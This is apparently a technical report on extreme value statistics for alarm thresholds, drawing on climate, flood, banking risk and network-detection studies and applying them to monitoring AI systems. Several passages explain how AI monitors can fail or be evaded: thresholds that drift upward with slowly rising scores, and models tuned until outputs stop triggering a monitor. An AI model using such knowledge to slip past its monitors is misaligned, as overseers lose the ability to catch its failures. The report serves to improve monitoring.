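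A trend model needs a measured quantity that drives the change and enough years of data to estimate its effect. Heatwave models can use global temperature. In an AI service, a new model version can change the scores suddenly, and the developer may have no similar earlier changes to estimate the effect from.

### Why short records mislead

*The effect of a short observational record on the statistics of temperature extremes*, by Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023), tests the standard method on climate simulations and artificial data. Fits to short records generally underestimated high return levels, which made severe heatwaves look rarer than they were. The bias has grown in recent decades as the warming trend has strengthened. In *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events* (2023), Zeder, Sippel and Fischer found that Bayesian fitting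 reduces the bias. They also found that symmetric confidence intervals misrepresent the uncertainty, as Belzile and Davison had warned.

For an AI system, the same bias would cause more false alarms than planned, and the worst-case forecast would make the system look safer than it is.

Machine learning made a larger test possible by reducing the computation needed for weather simulations. Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, ran 7,424 alternative versions of ten-day forecasts throughout that summer and recorded the highest temperature in each version at every place on land. They then fitted a GEV distribution to the highest temperatures from 58 of the versions and estimated the temperature that one version in 1,000 would exceed. About seven versions in the full set exceed that level, enough to check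 the estimate directly.

On average, the extrapolated temperature was almost 0.25 °C too low. It was too low over 65% of the land, and in some places by as much as 4 °C. The 95% intervals contained the full set's value at 91.7% of locations, close to the intended 95%, but they were 2.7 °C wide on average and nearly 10 °C at worst. The fits had passed the usual graphical checks. All these results come from a single set of 58 versions, and neighbouring places share the same weather, so another set could give a somewhat different bias.

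The comparison within one weather model is the better test of extrapolation, which did fairly well there for events about 17 times rarer than one per sample. In the paper's less favorable headline result, the large set gave hotter extremes than an extrapolation from 50 conventional forecasts for about 30% of land. Those forecasts came from a different weather model, and the two models differ in their average summer maxima, so this comparison mixes extrapolation error with differences between the models.

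Running more simulations is one remedy open to AI developers, who can run a model millions of times. But the results describe deployment only if the test inputs resemble what users will send.

### Borrowing data from similar places

When one place has too short a record, statisticians can combine it with records from similar places. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (Risser, 2024) tested this on 7,992 weather stations, each with at least 50 years of annual maxima. The study withheld about 1,540 exceptionally hot readings and checked whether the upper limits estimated from the remaining data were high enough to include them.

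With a separate fit for each station and a trend for greenhouse gases, only 16.2% of the readings had at least a 90% probability of lying within the limit. Adding four more explanatory variables, such as soil moisture and El Niño, lowered this share to 11.8%, because each station had too little data to estimate their effects. A model that also pooled information across neighbouring stations and allowed for heatwaves that hit several at once raised it to 85.7%.

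The improvement is large, but higher limits score better on this measure, and a limit of 100 °C would have been above every reading. The simplest model fit the remaining data best by the paper's own measure. Withholding the hottest readings also makes the tails look lighter, so all the methods may do better in real use.

Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023) pooled flood records from across Europe in *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*. From 8,023 river gauges, they picked out 510 megafloods since 2000, which were far larger than expected from local records. For each one, they looked for rivers in the same climatic region with a similar catchment area, average flood and variability. They then drew a line, called an envelope, above the largest floods on those rivers up to the year before the megaflood.

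The envelope was higher than the later flood in 95.5% of cases, and at least 86% of the floods reached less than three quarters of it. An envelope also has no return period. Bertola and colleagues say it is generally too high for designing most flood defences, but recommend it for emergency planning and for testing the safety of very large dams.

For the Ahr, 590 similar rivers gave an envelope of 1.57 m³/s per square kilometre, or about 1,170 m³/s at Altenahr. The paper puts the 2021 flood at only half that, but the reconstruction from high-water marks puts it at 85% to 102%, so the flood may have come close to the envelope or slightly exceeded it. The paper's lower figure may be a daily average rather than a momentary peak, because the database mixes the two. The envelope may be too low for the same reason. Even so, an envelope of 1,170 m³/s would have been a far better warning than the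 official 100-year level of 241 m³/s.

This kind of pooling works only if similar rivers can be recognised from their ordinary floods alone. Bertola and colleagues excluded the outliers when they chose the rivers, then checked that the extreme floods tended to come at the same time of year, which suggests similar causes. AI developers would need to share incident records, put their scores on a common scale, and have evidence that models which behave alike on ordinary inputs also fail alike on rare ones. The method also needs at least one similar system to have already had the extreme event, as the Timiș in Romania and several other rivers had before the Ahr flood.

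## What trading losses show when conditions change and people react

A bank that forecasts its trading losses can check the forecast the next day, while a flood engineer may wait centuries to learn whether a design level was right. Markets have therefore supplied thousands of tests of extreme value forecasts. They also add difficulties that rivers mostly lack, because conditions can change within days and traders know about the forecasts and respond to them.

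### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks use a version of the threshold z_q called value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio will exceed with probability q over a set period, often a single day. At q = 1% it is the 99% value at risk, and a day with a larger loss is a violation.

Value at risk gives no indication of how large the loss on such a day will be. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average loss on the days that exceed value at risk. If losses above u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, it equals

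z_q + (σ + ξ(z_q − u))/(1 − ξ).

The second term is the average excess over z_q, the quantity that the mean excess plot shows.

Value at risk can also rank portfolios in the wrong order. If two bonds each have an independent 0.7% chance of defaulting, each has a 99% value at risk of zero. A portfolio of both has a 1.4% chance of at least one default, so its 99% value at risk is the loss on one bond, even though spreading money over two bonds is normally safer.

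### Rescaling the tail every day

Large market moves come in spells, so a loss that would be extraordinary in a quiet month is unremarkable in a crisis. McNeil and Frey therefore write the loss on day t as

X_t = m_t + s_t·Z_t,

where m_t is the average loss expected from the previous day's information, s_t is the expected volatility, and the residuals Z_t are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Their procedure has three steps:

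1. Fit a GARCH model to the last 1,000 days. In this model, s_t² is a constant plus a multiple of the previous day's squared surprise plus a multiple of the previous s². A large move in either direction therefore raises the volatility forecast, and the effect then fades.
2. Divide each day's surprise by that day's volatility to get the residuals. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the 100 highest and calculate their threshold z_q.
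3. Forecast tomorrow's value at risk as m + s·z_q, using tomorrow's m and s.

For a stretch of the S&P index that included the 1987 crash, the fit gave u = 1.215, σ = 0.57 and ξ = 0.22, with a standard error of 0.12 for ξ. The resulting 99% quantile is 2.93 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. Value at risk is therefore a loss of about 2.9% when forecast volatility is 1%, and nearly 12% when it is 4%. The choice of tail matters more for expected shortfall, which is 42% above value at risk with the fitted tail and 15% above it with a normal tail.

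The procedure assumes that changing conditions move and stretch the distribution of losses but do not affect the shape of the residual tail. Newer methods often keep this assumption. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) predicts the scale from the whole curve of returns within a day, then multiplies it by a fixed tail.

When volatility rises, a bank can respond to its higher value at risk by holding more capital or cutting its positions, but an AI monitor that copied this procedure would only raise its threshold and ignore more high scores. That would keep false alarms within budget, but if real failures caused a burst of high scores, the threshold would rise while those failures were happening.

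### Five markets, day by day

McNeil and Frey repeated the procedure for each day in five historical series and compared each forecast with the next day's loss. The table gives the number of violations at the 99% level, then at the 99.5% level.

| Series | Days tested | Expected | McNeil and Frey's method | Changing volatility, normal residuals | Generalized Pareto tail, volatility ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
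| S&P index | 7,414 | 74 / 37 | 73 / 43 | 104 / 63 | 86 / 50 |
| DAX index | 5,146 | 51 / 26 | 55 / 24 | 74 / 44 | 59 / 36 |
| BMW shares | 5,146 | 51 / 26 | 48 / 29 | 86 / 57 | 55 / 31 |
| Dollar–pound rate | 3,274 | 33 / 16 | 35 / 21 | 56 / 41 | 35 / 21 |
| Gold | 3,413 | 34 / 17 | 25 / 18 | 43 / 33 | 25 / 11 |

Each method was tested fifteen times, including the tests at the 95% level. The tests never rejected McNeil and Frey's method at the 5% significance level. They rejected the method that assumes normal residuals eleven times and the method that ignores volatility three times.

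They also never rejected a GARCH model with residuals from the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution. At 99.5% it had 136 violations across the five series, McNeil and Frey's method had 135, and the expected number was 122. So most of the improvement over normal residuals comes from allowing heavy tails at all, and these counts are little reason to prefer the generalized Pareto distribution. McNeil and Frey prefer it because the t-distribution gives gains and losses the same tail. In the S&P example, ξ was 0.22 for losses and −0.10 for gains.

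The tests also involve almost no extrapolation, because a window of 1,000 days contains about five losses beyond the 99.5% level. The results are good evidence for daily rescaling but provide little evidence about thresholds far beyond the sample.

The method was less accurate at forecasting the size of losses beyond value at risk. In four of fifteen tests, these losses were significantly larger than the expected shortfall it had forecast. Forecasts that assumed normal residuals failed every such test. For longer periods, a common shortcut is to multiply one-day value at risk by the square root of the number of days. For ten-day S&P losses at the 99% level, this shortcut produced 206 violations where 74 were expected, while simulating ten-day paths from the fitted model produced 85.

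A more recent example shows how much value-at-risk forecasts can depend on the volatility model. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) fits generalized Pareto tails to the residuals of three French shares over 2,777 days. With one GARCH variant, the back-test did not reject the 99% value at risk for any of the shares at the 5% level. With another, it firmly rejected the forecasts for one share. The volatility forecasts are the more likely cause, because the residual threshold only moved from 3.33 to 3.31.

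### Extremes that arrive together

Suppose daily losses are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on 95% of days and 3 on the other 5%, and that the turbulent days come in spells. In the long run, losses exceed a fixed threshold of 2.91 on 1% of days, but they do so on about 0.2% of calm days and 17% of turbulent ones. A twenty-day turbulent spell therefore has more than three such losses on average. McNeil and Frey saw this pattern around the crash of October 1987, when losses repeatedly exceeded the threshold that did not adjust for volatility.

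The extremal index, θ, measures this kind of clustering. In many series with short-range dependence, the probability that none of n scores exceeds a high level z is close to F(z)^(θn) when n is large. θ lies between 0 and 1, and independent scores have θ = 1. Clusters of extremes contain 1/θ exceedances on average, so θ = 0.2 means about five exceedances per cluster.

Clustering changes when cases exceed a correct threshold, but not the long-run share that do. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one alarm in a run of 10,000 cases falls from 63% without clustering to 18% when θ = 0.2, but a run with any alarms has five or six on average. An operator who staffs for the average will have idle reviewers most of the time and a backlog during a burst.

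A record without failures also becomes weaker evidence. With θ = 0.2, 3,000 cases without a failure count as only about 600 independent ones, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 200 instead of one in 1,000. An operator who calculates the rate per case from daily maxima and treats cases within a day as independent will underestimate it by a factor of up to five.

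Peaks over threshold can still be used when large losses cluster. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) explain that fitting the excesses as if they were independent should give consistent parameter estimates. But the usual standard errors are too small, because the excesses in a cluster are not separate events. Dividing the losses by volatility first removes much of the clustering, which is another argument for McNeil and Frey's approach.

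### What 250 days can check

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, also tests value-at-risk models by counting. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its one-day 99% value at risk with the outcome on each of the last 250 trading days. The number of violations puts the model in a green, amber or red zone, and a worse zone raises the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind the zones, assuming independent days:

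| Zone | Violations in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if true rate is 1% | Chance if 2% | Chance if 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

A model with twice the permitted violation rate has a 44% chance of ending the year in the green zone. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off would both pass accurate models and reject inaccurate ones. In the red zone, the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model. Individual trading desks have a separate test, and can no longer use their model after more than 12 violations at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level within a year.

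The 250 days in this test are far too few to check a claim about losses that occur once in 10,000 days. A correct model would have a 97.5% chance of no violations in that time, and a model that understated the rate tenfold would still have a 78% chance. Confirming the claim with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent days without a violation, or 120 years of trading. Even the 24,393 days in McNeil and Frey's five series would contain only two or three such losses.

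Testing forecasts on many shares at once gives more data, but a crash hits most of them together. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) compares extreme value forecasts with two alternatives across many shares, and therefore also checks how often the shares' extreme residuals coincide.

Tests that use the size of losses can get more information from each violation. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) studies a procedure that accumulates evidence against a forecaster day by day. In simulations with a true ξ of 0.2, it was more likely to detect a wrong ξ than a wrong σ, especially at the 99.9% level. This fits the threshold formula. If the forecaster starts from the top 5% of losses and uses 0.1 for ξ, the distance from u to the threshold is 8% too short at the 99% level and 19% too short at 99.9%. An error in σ changes that distance by the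 same percentage at both levels.

The current Basel standard bases capital on expected shortfall, which banks must calibrate to a period of stress, according to the Basel Committee (2020). Back-testing still counts value-at-risk violations. Governments have been slow to adopt the standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) sets 1 January 2027 as the starting date in the EU, with temporary relief for banks until the end of 2029. Britain's rules for internal models start a year after the EU's, according to HM Treasury. The US proposal of March 2026 would also replace value at risk with expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its capital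 rules. Few banks may end up using their own models under any of these rules. The Commission describes adoption of internal models worldwide as very limited, and Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect the latest reforms to raise it only slightly.

### The Swiss franc's artificial calm

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank capped the franc at 1.20 to the euro by buying euros whenever necessary. The exchange rate barely moved for months at a time. On 15 January 2015 the bank gave up the cap, and the euro fell about 14% against the franc in a day.

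Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, applied six standard methods to the 1,000 trading days before the announcement. The accompanying web page, also called *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (2015), gives the forecasts for a position of €1,000. These are five of them:

| Method | 99% value at risk, 15 January | Implied frequency of the fall | 99% value at risk, 19 January |
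|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking past losses | €14.04 | Not calculable | €14.90 |
| Extreme value theory | €13.90 | Once in 109 years | €15.89 |
| Normal, equal weights | €11.42 | Less than once in 10^217 years | €16.19 |
| GARCH, Student's t residuals | €2.10 | Once in 13.9 million years | €218.01 |
| GARCH, normal residuals | €1.71 | Too rare to calculate | €123.48 |

The loss was about ten times the largest forecast. (The article itself gives 2.1 million years for the Student's t model, which hardly changes the conclusion.) The GARCH models, which had adapted well in ordinary markets, did worst here because the calm before the jump led them to forecast low risk. After the jump, they erred the other way and forecast enormous risk, although the gap between the capped price and the market price had closed.

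Danielsson fitted the extreme value model to raw returns, so it still partly reflected larger moves in 2011. McNeil and Frey's method was not in the comparison, but it would probably have done much worse. The normal GARCH forecast implies a volatility of 0.07%, so the fall was more than 200 standard deviations. With the residual tail from the S&P example, a move that large would happen about once in 16 million years.

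Danielsson calls the extreme value model's estimate of once a century "somewhat reasonable", but it depends heavily on the sample. The same method gives once in 2,790 years with data ending in 2012, and once in 4,880 years with only the last 500 days. These estimates differ from the first by factors of 26 and 45. Danielsson concludes that the changes in sample make no material difference, which is true of the normal models, whose estimates were absurd in every version, but not of extreme value theory. The published figures imply a power-law tail with ξ of about 0.43 in the first sample, 0.26 in the second and 0.34 in the third, so the one plausible estimate may owe a good deal to luck.

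Calibrating to a period of stress would not have solved the problem either. The sample ending in 2012 included the turbulence of 2011, and it gave an expected shortfall of only €21. The relevant information was about the policy. Danielsson argues that anyone who looked at the movements of 2011 and the rising cost of holding the cap should have thought it fairly likely that the cap would be removed, and inevitable that a large jump would follow if it was. Jean-Pierre Danthine, then vice-chairman of the Swiss National Bank, goes further in *SNB's Danthine*, saying that the end of the cap was "absolutely certain" and criticising market participants who called the surge impossible to predict. But even someone certain that the cap would end would have needed to know the date to make a one-day forecast.

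A filter that blocks risky requests before an AI system can act on them creates a similar calm, so scores collected while the filter works are poor evidence about the tail after it fails.

### Traders who respond to the limit

When a bank limits a trader's value at risk, it uses a forecast of losses to control those losses. Suppose the limit is €1 million and the 99% threshold is 2.93 standard deviations. At a volatility of 1%, the trader can hold a position of about €34 million. If volatility doubles, the trader has to sell half of it. One trader's sale hardly moves prices, but if many banks use similar models and limits, they all sell at once, prices fall further and volatility rises again. The earlier losses came from a market in which fewer people had to sell, so a tail estimated from them may understate the risk of extreme losses in the new market. Danielsson has studied such "endogenous"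 extremes with Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand.

Traders can also take risks that the limit doesn't capture. Consider a contract that earns €10,000 on most days but has a 0.4% chance each day of losing €5 million. It loses money on average, yet its 99% value at risk shows a gain. It would produce an average of one violation a year, well inside the green zone. Expected shortfall would reveal the risk if the bank knew the probabilities, but a year's data has a 37% chance of containing no large loss. A developer who adjusted a model until its outputs stopped setting off a monitor could accidentally create the same kind of hidden tail, and attackers would create one deliberately.

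Defenders of these methods disagree about how quickly a limit should respond to changes in volatility. A referee worried that McNeil and Frey's forecasts would make capital requirements swing wildly. McNeil and Frey replied that a bank can change its exposure faster than its capital, that risk does vary with volatility, and that estimating a risk is a separate problem from deciding how much capital to require for it. Danielsson and de Vries, in *Value at Risk and Extreme Returns*, defend methods that ignore current volatility for long horizons, and note that many institutions prefer them because they avoid frequent changes to traders' limits. The Basel rules for trading desks also tend to slow the response, because they give equal weight to each day of the past year and restrict how banks can rescale past returns. A slower limit forces fewer sudden sales but leaves traders with large positions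 when markets become turbulent.

Separating estimation from decisions is useful as long as the decisions don't alter the data. The Basel Committee partly enforces this separation by requiring each bank to count violations twice, once with its actual losses and once with the losses it would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The larger count determines the bank's zone. The second count excludes the results of the bank's own trades that day, but it still uses that day's market prices, which include the effect of every other bank's selling.

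## Extreme value thresholds on live data streams

A monitor on a busy computer network may need to update its threshold many times a second, whereas banks refit their loss forecasts once a day. In 2017, Siffer and colleagues published SPOT (streaming peaks over threshold), which they believed was the first use of extreme value theory to find outliers in a data stream. Machine learning researchers still build detectors on SPOT, for systems from web servers to spacecraft.

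### How SPOT sets and updates its threshold

SPOT works in four steps:

1. Collect about 1,000 scores for calibration. Nobody has to label them.
2. Set u at the 98th percentile, which leaves about 20 excesses, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them by maximum likelihood.
3. Choose q and calculate z_q with the threshold formula.
4. Compare each new score with u and z_q. If it is above z_q, raise an alarm and leave the score out of all later calculations. If it lies between u and z_q, add its excess to the others, refit the tail and recalculate z_q. If it is below u, only count it.

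The algorithm has to store only the excesses, about 2% of the stream, and it could process more than 1,000 scores a second on an ordinary laptop.

Twenty excesses are very few for estimating a tail. If the tail is exponential with a scale of 1 and q is one in 10,000, the threshold should be 5.3 above u, and the large-sample formulas give its estimate a standard error of about 2.3. Later scores improve the estimate, which is the main reason to update it. But SPOT discards every score it flags. If the first threshold is too low, the discarded scores include many ordinary ones, and the remaining scores make the tail look as if it ends near the threshold, so the error can take a long time to correct.

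Siffer and colleagues checked the threshold on streams of 15,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, with q set to one in 1,000 and calibration samples of 300 to 5,000. The error in the threshold shrank as scores arrived and ended at about the same level for every sample size. This supports updating but not extrapolation, because by then each stream contained about 15 scores as rare as the target. The error in the threshold also looks smaller than the error in the false alarm rate. A threshold 5% below the correct value of 3.09 would give 1.7 false alarms per 1,000 cases instead of one.

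### Subtracting a moving average

SPOT assumes that the distribution of scores never changes. DSPOT, the version for drifting streams, subtracts the average of the last d unflagged scores from each new score and runs SPOT on the differences, so the threshold rises and falls with recent scores. DSPOT adjusts only for changes in the average, so a stream that becomes more variable around the same average will set off extra alarms. McNeil and Frey also divided each loss by its forecast volatility.

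Siffer and colleagues ran DSPOT on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, with d = 450. The peaks tended to rise above the trend for the first 8,000 minutes and fall below it afterward. DSPOT kept every earlier excess in memory, so its upper threshold stayed too high for the rest of the record. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent excesses, which would make the threshold adapt faster but leave fewer points for the fit.

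### A test on network attacks

Attackers often look for weak points in a network by sending floods of SYN packets, which request new connections. Siffer and colleagues used fifteen-minute traffic recordings from two successive days in August 2012 to calculate the share of SYN packets in every 50-millisecond window. They calibrated SPOT on the last 1,000 windows of the first day, less than a minute of traffic, and ran it on the second day with q set to one in 10,000. When they counted all the traffic in a flagged window as flagged, SPOT caught 86% of the attack traffic with a false alarm rate of just under 4%.

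That rate is nearly 400 times q, but q is a target for windows, while the 4% applies to individual traffic records, and one flagged window can hold many harmless records. The second recording had about 18,000 windows, so at a rate of q, fewer than two harmless windows should have set off an alarm. The labels came from MAWILab, a project that combines several automatic detectors, so the 86% partly measures agreement with other software.

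Any q between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 gave good detection with few false alarms, which Siffer and colleagues present as room for error in choosing q. But if a hundredfold change in q hardly alters the outcome, q is a loose sensitivity setting rather than a false alarm rate. The score may be part of the reason, since a share of packets can't exceed 1, and a bounded tail puts the thresholds for different values of q close together.

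The SPOT team later built a complete network tool around the algorithm. *Netspot* (Siffer, Termier and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool as a module for a larger monitoring system, not a detector for every kind of attack.

### Targets that counting can reach

Many recent detectors use the method at false alarm rates that don't require it. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) monitor readings from two European Space Agency missions. Every month they retrain a model on the previous month's data, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 2% of its scores, and set the threshold for a target false alarm rate of 1%. If that top 2% contains fewer than 30 scores, they use the 99th percentile of all the scores instead.

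Half of the top 2% of scores lie in the top 1%, so the alarm threshold is roughly the median of the excesses. Even with the minimum of 30 excesses, about 15 would lie above it. A month of readings at 30-second intervals gives about 1,700 excesses, and sorting them would give nearly the same threshold as the fitted curve.

*A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82* (2026) describes a search for flares in 9,104 quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. An extreme value threshold with a 1% false alarm probability picked out 92 quasars, almost the same number as the 91 in the top 1%. The threshold came from a curve fitted to those same quasars, so it would have picked out about that many even if none had flared.

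*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) compares the fitted threshold with the plain quantile at rates of 1% and 0.1%. It states that it does not test rates below one divided by the sample size, so its results, like the back-tests on market losses, give little evidence about a threshold for one case in a million.

For language model agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets alarm thresholds without fitting a tail, using monitors that score a model's internal activations. It ranks the calibration scores and sets the threshold at the lowest one that keeps the false alarm rate within budget with a stated confidence. If the calibration sample is too small, it sets no alarm. For a 5% rate with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, in line with the rule of three. The paper treats separately whether any valid threshold catches a useful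 share of failures, which the 59 cases can't show. At false alarm rates of 1% or 5%, ranking is better than fitting a tail because enough cases are easy to collect.

### What remains of the stated rate

Operators rarely use the calculated threshold unchanged. Alcarria and colleagues mix 5% of each month's calculated threshold with 95% of the old one, then limit the change to 5% in either direction. Since their scores are never negative, the limit takes effect only when the calculated threshold is more than twice the old one. The mixing has a far larger effect, because after a lasting change in the scores, the threshold takes more than 13 months to move halfway to its new level, and one of the two missions has only 40 months of tests.

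Alcarria and colleagues report that their detector left 97.7% of ordinary readings unflagged on the first mission and 80.1% on the second. The false alarm rates were therefore about 2% and 20%, against a target of 1% that they say is not guaranteed. Slow mixing is one likely cause of the gap. Another is that they calibrate on the model's training data, which usually gets lower scores than new data. They also merge alarms less than six hours apart into one event, which raises the rate further if the readings in between count as flagged.

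Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso (2026), in *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, multiply the SPOT threshold by a factor, which is 1 in all their reported settings and so has no effect there. Any other value would change the false alarm rate by an amount that depends on the tail. For exponential scores that start at zero, a factor of 0.9 raises the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 4,000. Their score is a negative log-likelihood, which can fall below zero, and if the threshold were negative, a factor above 1 would lower it.

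In one mobile network detector, q may have little to do with the final alarm rate. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (Nguyen, El Malki and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for attackers who flood a base station with connection requests that they never complete. One of its thresholds applies to the number of requests per second, with q set to 3 in 10,000. The detector refits this threshold from three minutes of data, or 180 counts, and estimates both ξ and σ from the top 2% of them, which is about four counts.

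At the stated rate, about 9% of normal five-minute periods would contain at least one second above the threshold. The detector requires two such seconds in a row, which would make false alarms extremely rare if the seconds were independent. But the published accuracy and precision imply a false alarm rate of about 2.6%, which no one could have predicted from q.

A simpler rule, the mean plus three standard deviations, had a false alarm rate of about 21% on the same data. But Nguyen and colleagues calculated that rule from an earlier weekday and the extreme value threshold from the last few minutes, so fresher data may explain much of the improvement. The network operator had recorded only fifteen-minute totals, so the researchers generated the counts for each second from a Poisson distribution cut off at twice its average. The cutoff removed the far tail of normal traffic before they fitted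 it.

Such results are even harder to compare across papers because different studies use different versions of SPOT, as *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) notes. That work uses the name SPOT for DSPOT.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) treats an extreme value threshold as a fitted setting that does not certify a false alarm rate, and recommends checking it on held-out data. The check has to cover the whole alarm, including any smoothing, multiplying and waiting for confirmation. Many operators could collect enough harmless cases to confirm a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, but confirming one in a million takes so many cases that an operator who had them would have little need to extrapolate.

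### Scoring rules that flatter detectors

Benchmarks usually reduce a detector's performance to one number, which can hide the trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of failures that the detector catches. The spacecraft detector's score is a variant that gives precision more weight and penalizes flagging too many ordinary readings. It was 0.700 on the first mission and 0.698 on the second, even though the detector caught 41% of the anomalies on the first and 62% on the second, and its false alarm rates differed almost ninefold.

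Other rules can make a useless detector look excellent. Under a common one, called point adjustment, a single alarm anywhere in a failure counts as detecting every point in it. Suppose a stream has 100,000 points, including five failures of 1,000 points each, and a detector flags 1% of points at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one point in each failure, so its adjusted recall is practically 100%. It also raises about 950 false alarms, but because all 5,000 failure points count as detected, its precision is 84% and its F1 score is 91%. Without the adjustment, its F1 score is under 2%.

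Some benchmarks also choose the threshold after looking at the labels, which an operator can't do. *FourStat* (Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 311 series, each with exactly one anomaly and an anomaly-free training period. The best detector had a perfect threshold, meaning one that catches the anomaly without any false alarms, in 196 series. A slightly simpler version had one in 188, and the researchers then set that version's threshold by standard rules from the training scores alone. The table summarises the F1 scores for nine types of anomaly, using only series in which a perfect threshold existed.

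| Rule for the threshold | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Average of the nine types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Mean plus 5 standard deviations | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| High quantile | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Block maxima | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Peaks over threshold | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Peaks over threshold did best on average, and beat both the quantile and the three-standard-deviation rule on every type. This is some of the better evidence for using it. But picking the threshold from the labels would have given the detector a perfect score on all these series, about twice the best practical rule's score. As with the spacecraft, part of the gap may come from calibrating on scores from the training data. Hadian and colleagues conclude that choosing a threshold without labels remains an open problem.

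### Thresholds that follow rising scores

Updating helps when ordinary scores drift, but it can also hide a failure that develops slowly. Suppose scores rise by r with every case. The gap between the newest score and the average of the d scores before it grows until the rise has lasted d cases, then stays at r(d + 1)/2. With d = 450 and a rise of 0.02 per case, the gap levels off at about 4.5. If the DSPOT threshold is 5 above the moving average and there is no random variation, the alarm never sounds, even after 10,000 cases, when scores have risen by 200. A fixed threshold 5 above the starting level would have detected the rise after about 250 cases.

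*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes a scheme for AI agents that adapts even more readily. It subtracts a rolling mean from each measurement, divides by a rolling standard deviation, and combines the results into scores. It then raises an alarm when a score moves too far from its own moving average. If a measurement rises steadily, its rolling standard deviation and its distance from the rolling mean both grow in proportion to the slope, so their ratio settles at about 1.7 however steep the rise is. Once the moving average catches up with this constant value, a measurement that is getting steadily worse looks stable. The scheme may raise an alarm when the rise begins, but if it doesn't, it is unlikely to raise one later.

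Nguyen and colleagues anticipated that an attacker could exploit this problem by raising the request rate gradually. They leave the most recent 30 seconds out of each threshold calculation. This delays the effect but doesn't remove it, because requests from a ten-minute climb still enter the three-minute window. Each simulated attack ran at a single rate, so the tests don't show how well the delay works.

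The slow spacecraft threshold, by contrast, takes years to adjust to a large rise in the scores, so it would keep flagging a gradual failure, but it would also keep flagging a harmless change. An operator can't distinguish the two from the scores alone, so people have to review some of the cases, including ones the monitor did not flag.

### Alarms on several measures at once

Most operators watch more than one score. *Thresholding Events of Extreme in Simultaneous Monitoring of Multiple Risks* (Einmahl, Li and Liu, 2009) develops joint thresholds for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to label the worst 0.15% of airline performances "concern" and the rest of the worst 1% "advisory". The data were 570 monthly observations from ten airlines, each giving the number of incidents relative to fleet size and the share of operations that broke operating rules, so fewer than one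 would be expected in the "concern" region.

An airline enters a region if either measure is too high. Many pairs of thresholds flag the same total share of cases, so one more condition is necessary. The aviation industry considered rule violations twice as important as incidents, and Einmahl and colleagues therefore let violations exceed their threshold twice as often. If incidents exceed theirs with probability p₁, violations do so with probability 2p₁, and the total probability of an alarm is

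p ≈ p₁·l,

where l depends on how often the two extremes coincide. It is 2 if an extreme incident rate always comes with extreme violations, and 3 if extremes never coincide. The data gave 2.70, so both measures are extreme in only about 11% of alarms. For p = 0.15%, this makes p₁ about 0.056%, and the violations get 0.111%. The last step is to extrapolate each measure separately to its own rare level.

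In simulations with 1,000 heavy-tailed observations and a target joint alarm rate of one in 1,000, the typical error was 70% to 80% of the target for extrapolation and about 150% for counting. The two methods were much closer at a target of three in 1,000. But extrapolation required a lot of judgement. For the incident threshold, the automatic procedure for choosing how many top values to use gave acceptable answers in only 22 of 50 attempts, even after the researchers narrowed its search. They averaged the results.

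For alarms that sound when any measure is too high, the operator needs only a rough estimate of how often the extremes coincide. Assuming that they never coincide would have made the airline alarm rate only 10% lower than intended. But the uncertainty grows with the number of monitors. If a company runs twenty classifiers on the same traffic, each with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, between one and twenty cases in 10,000 will set off at least one of them.

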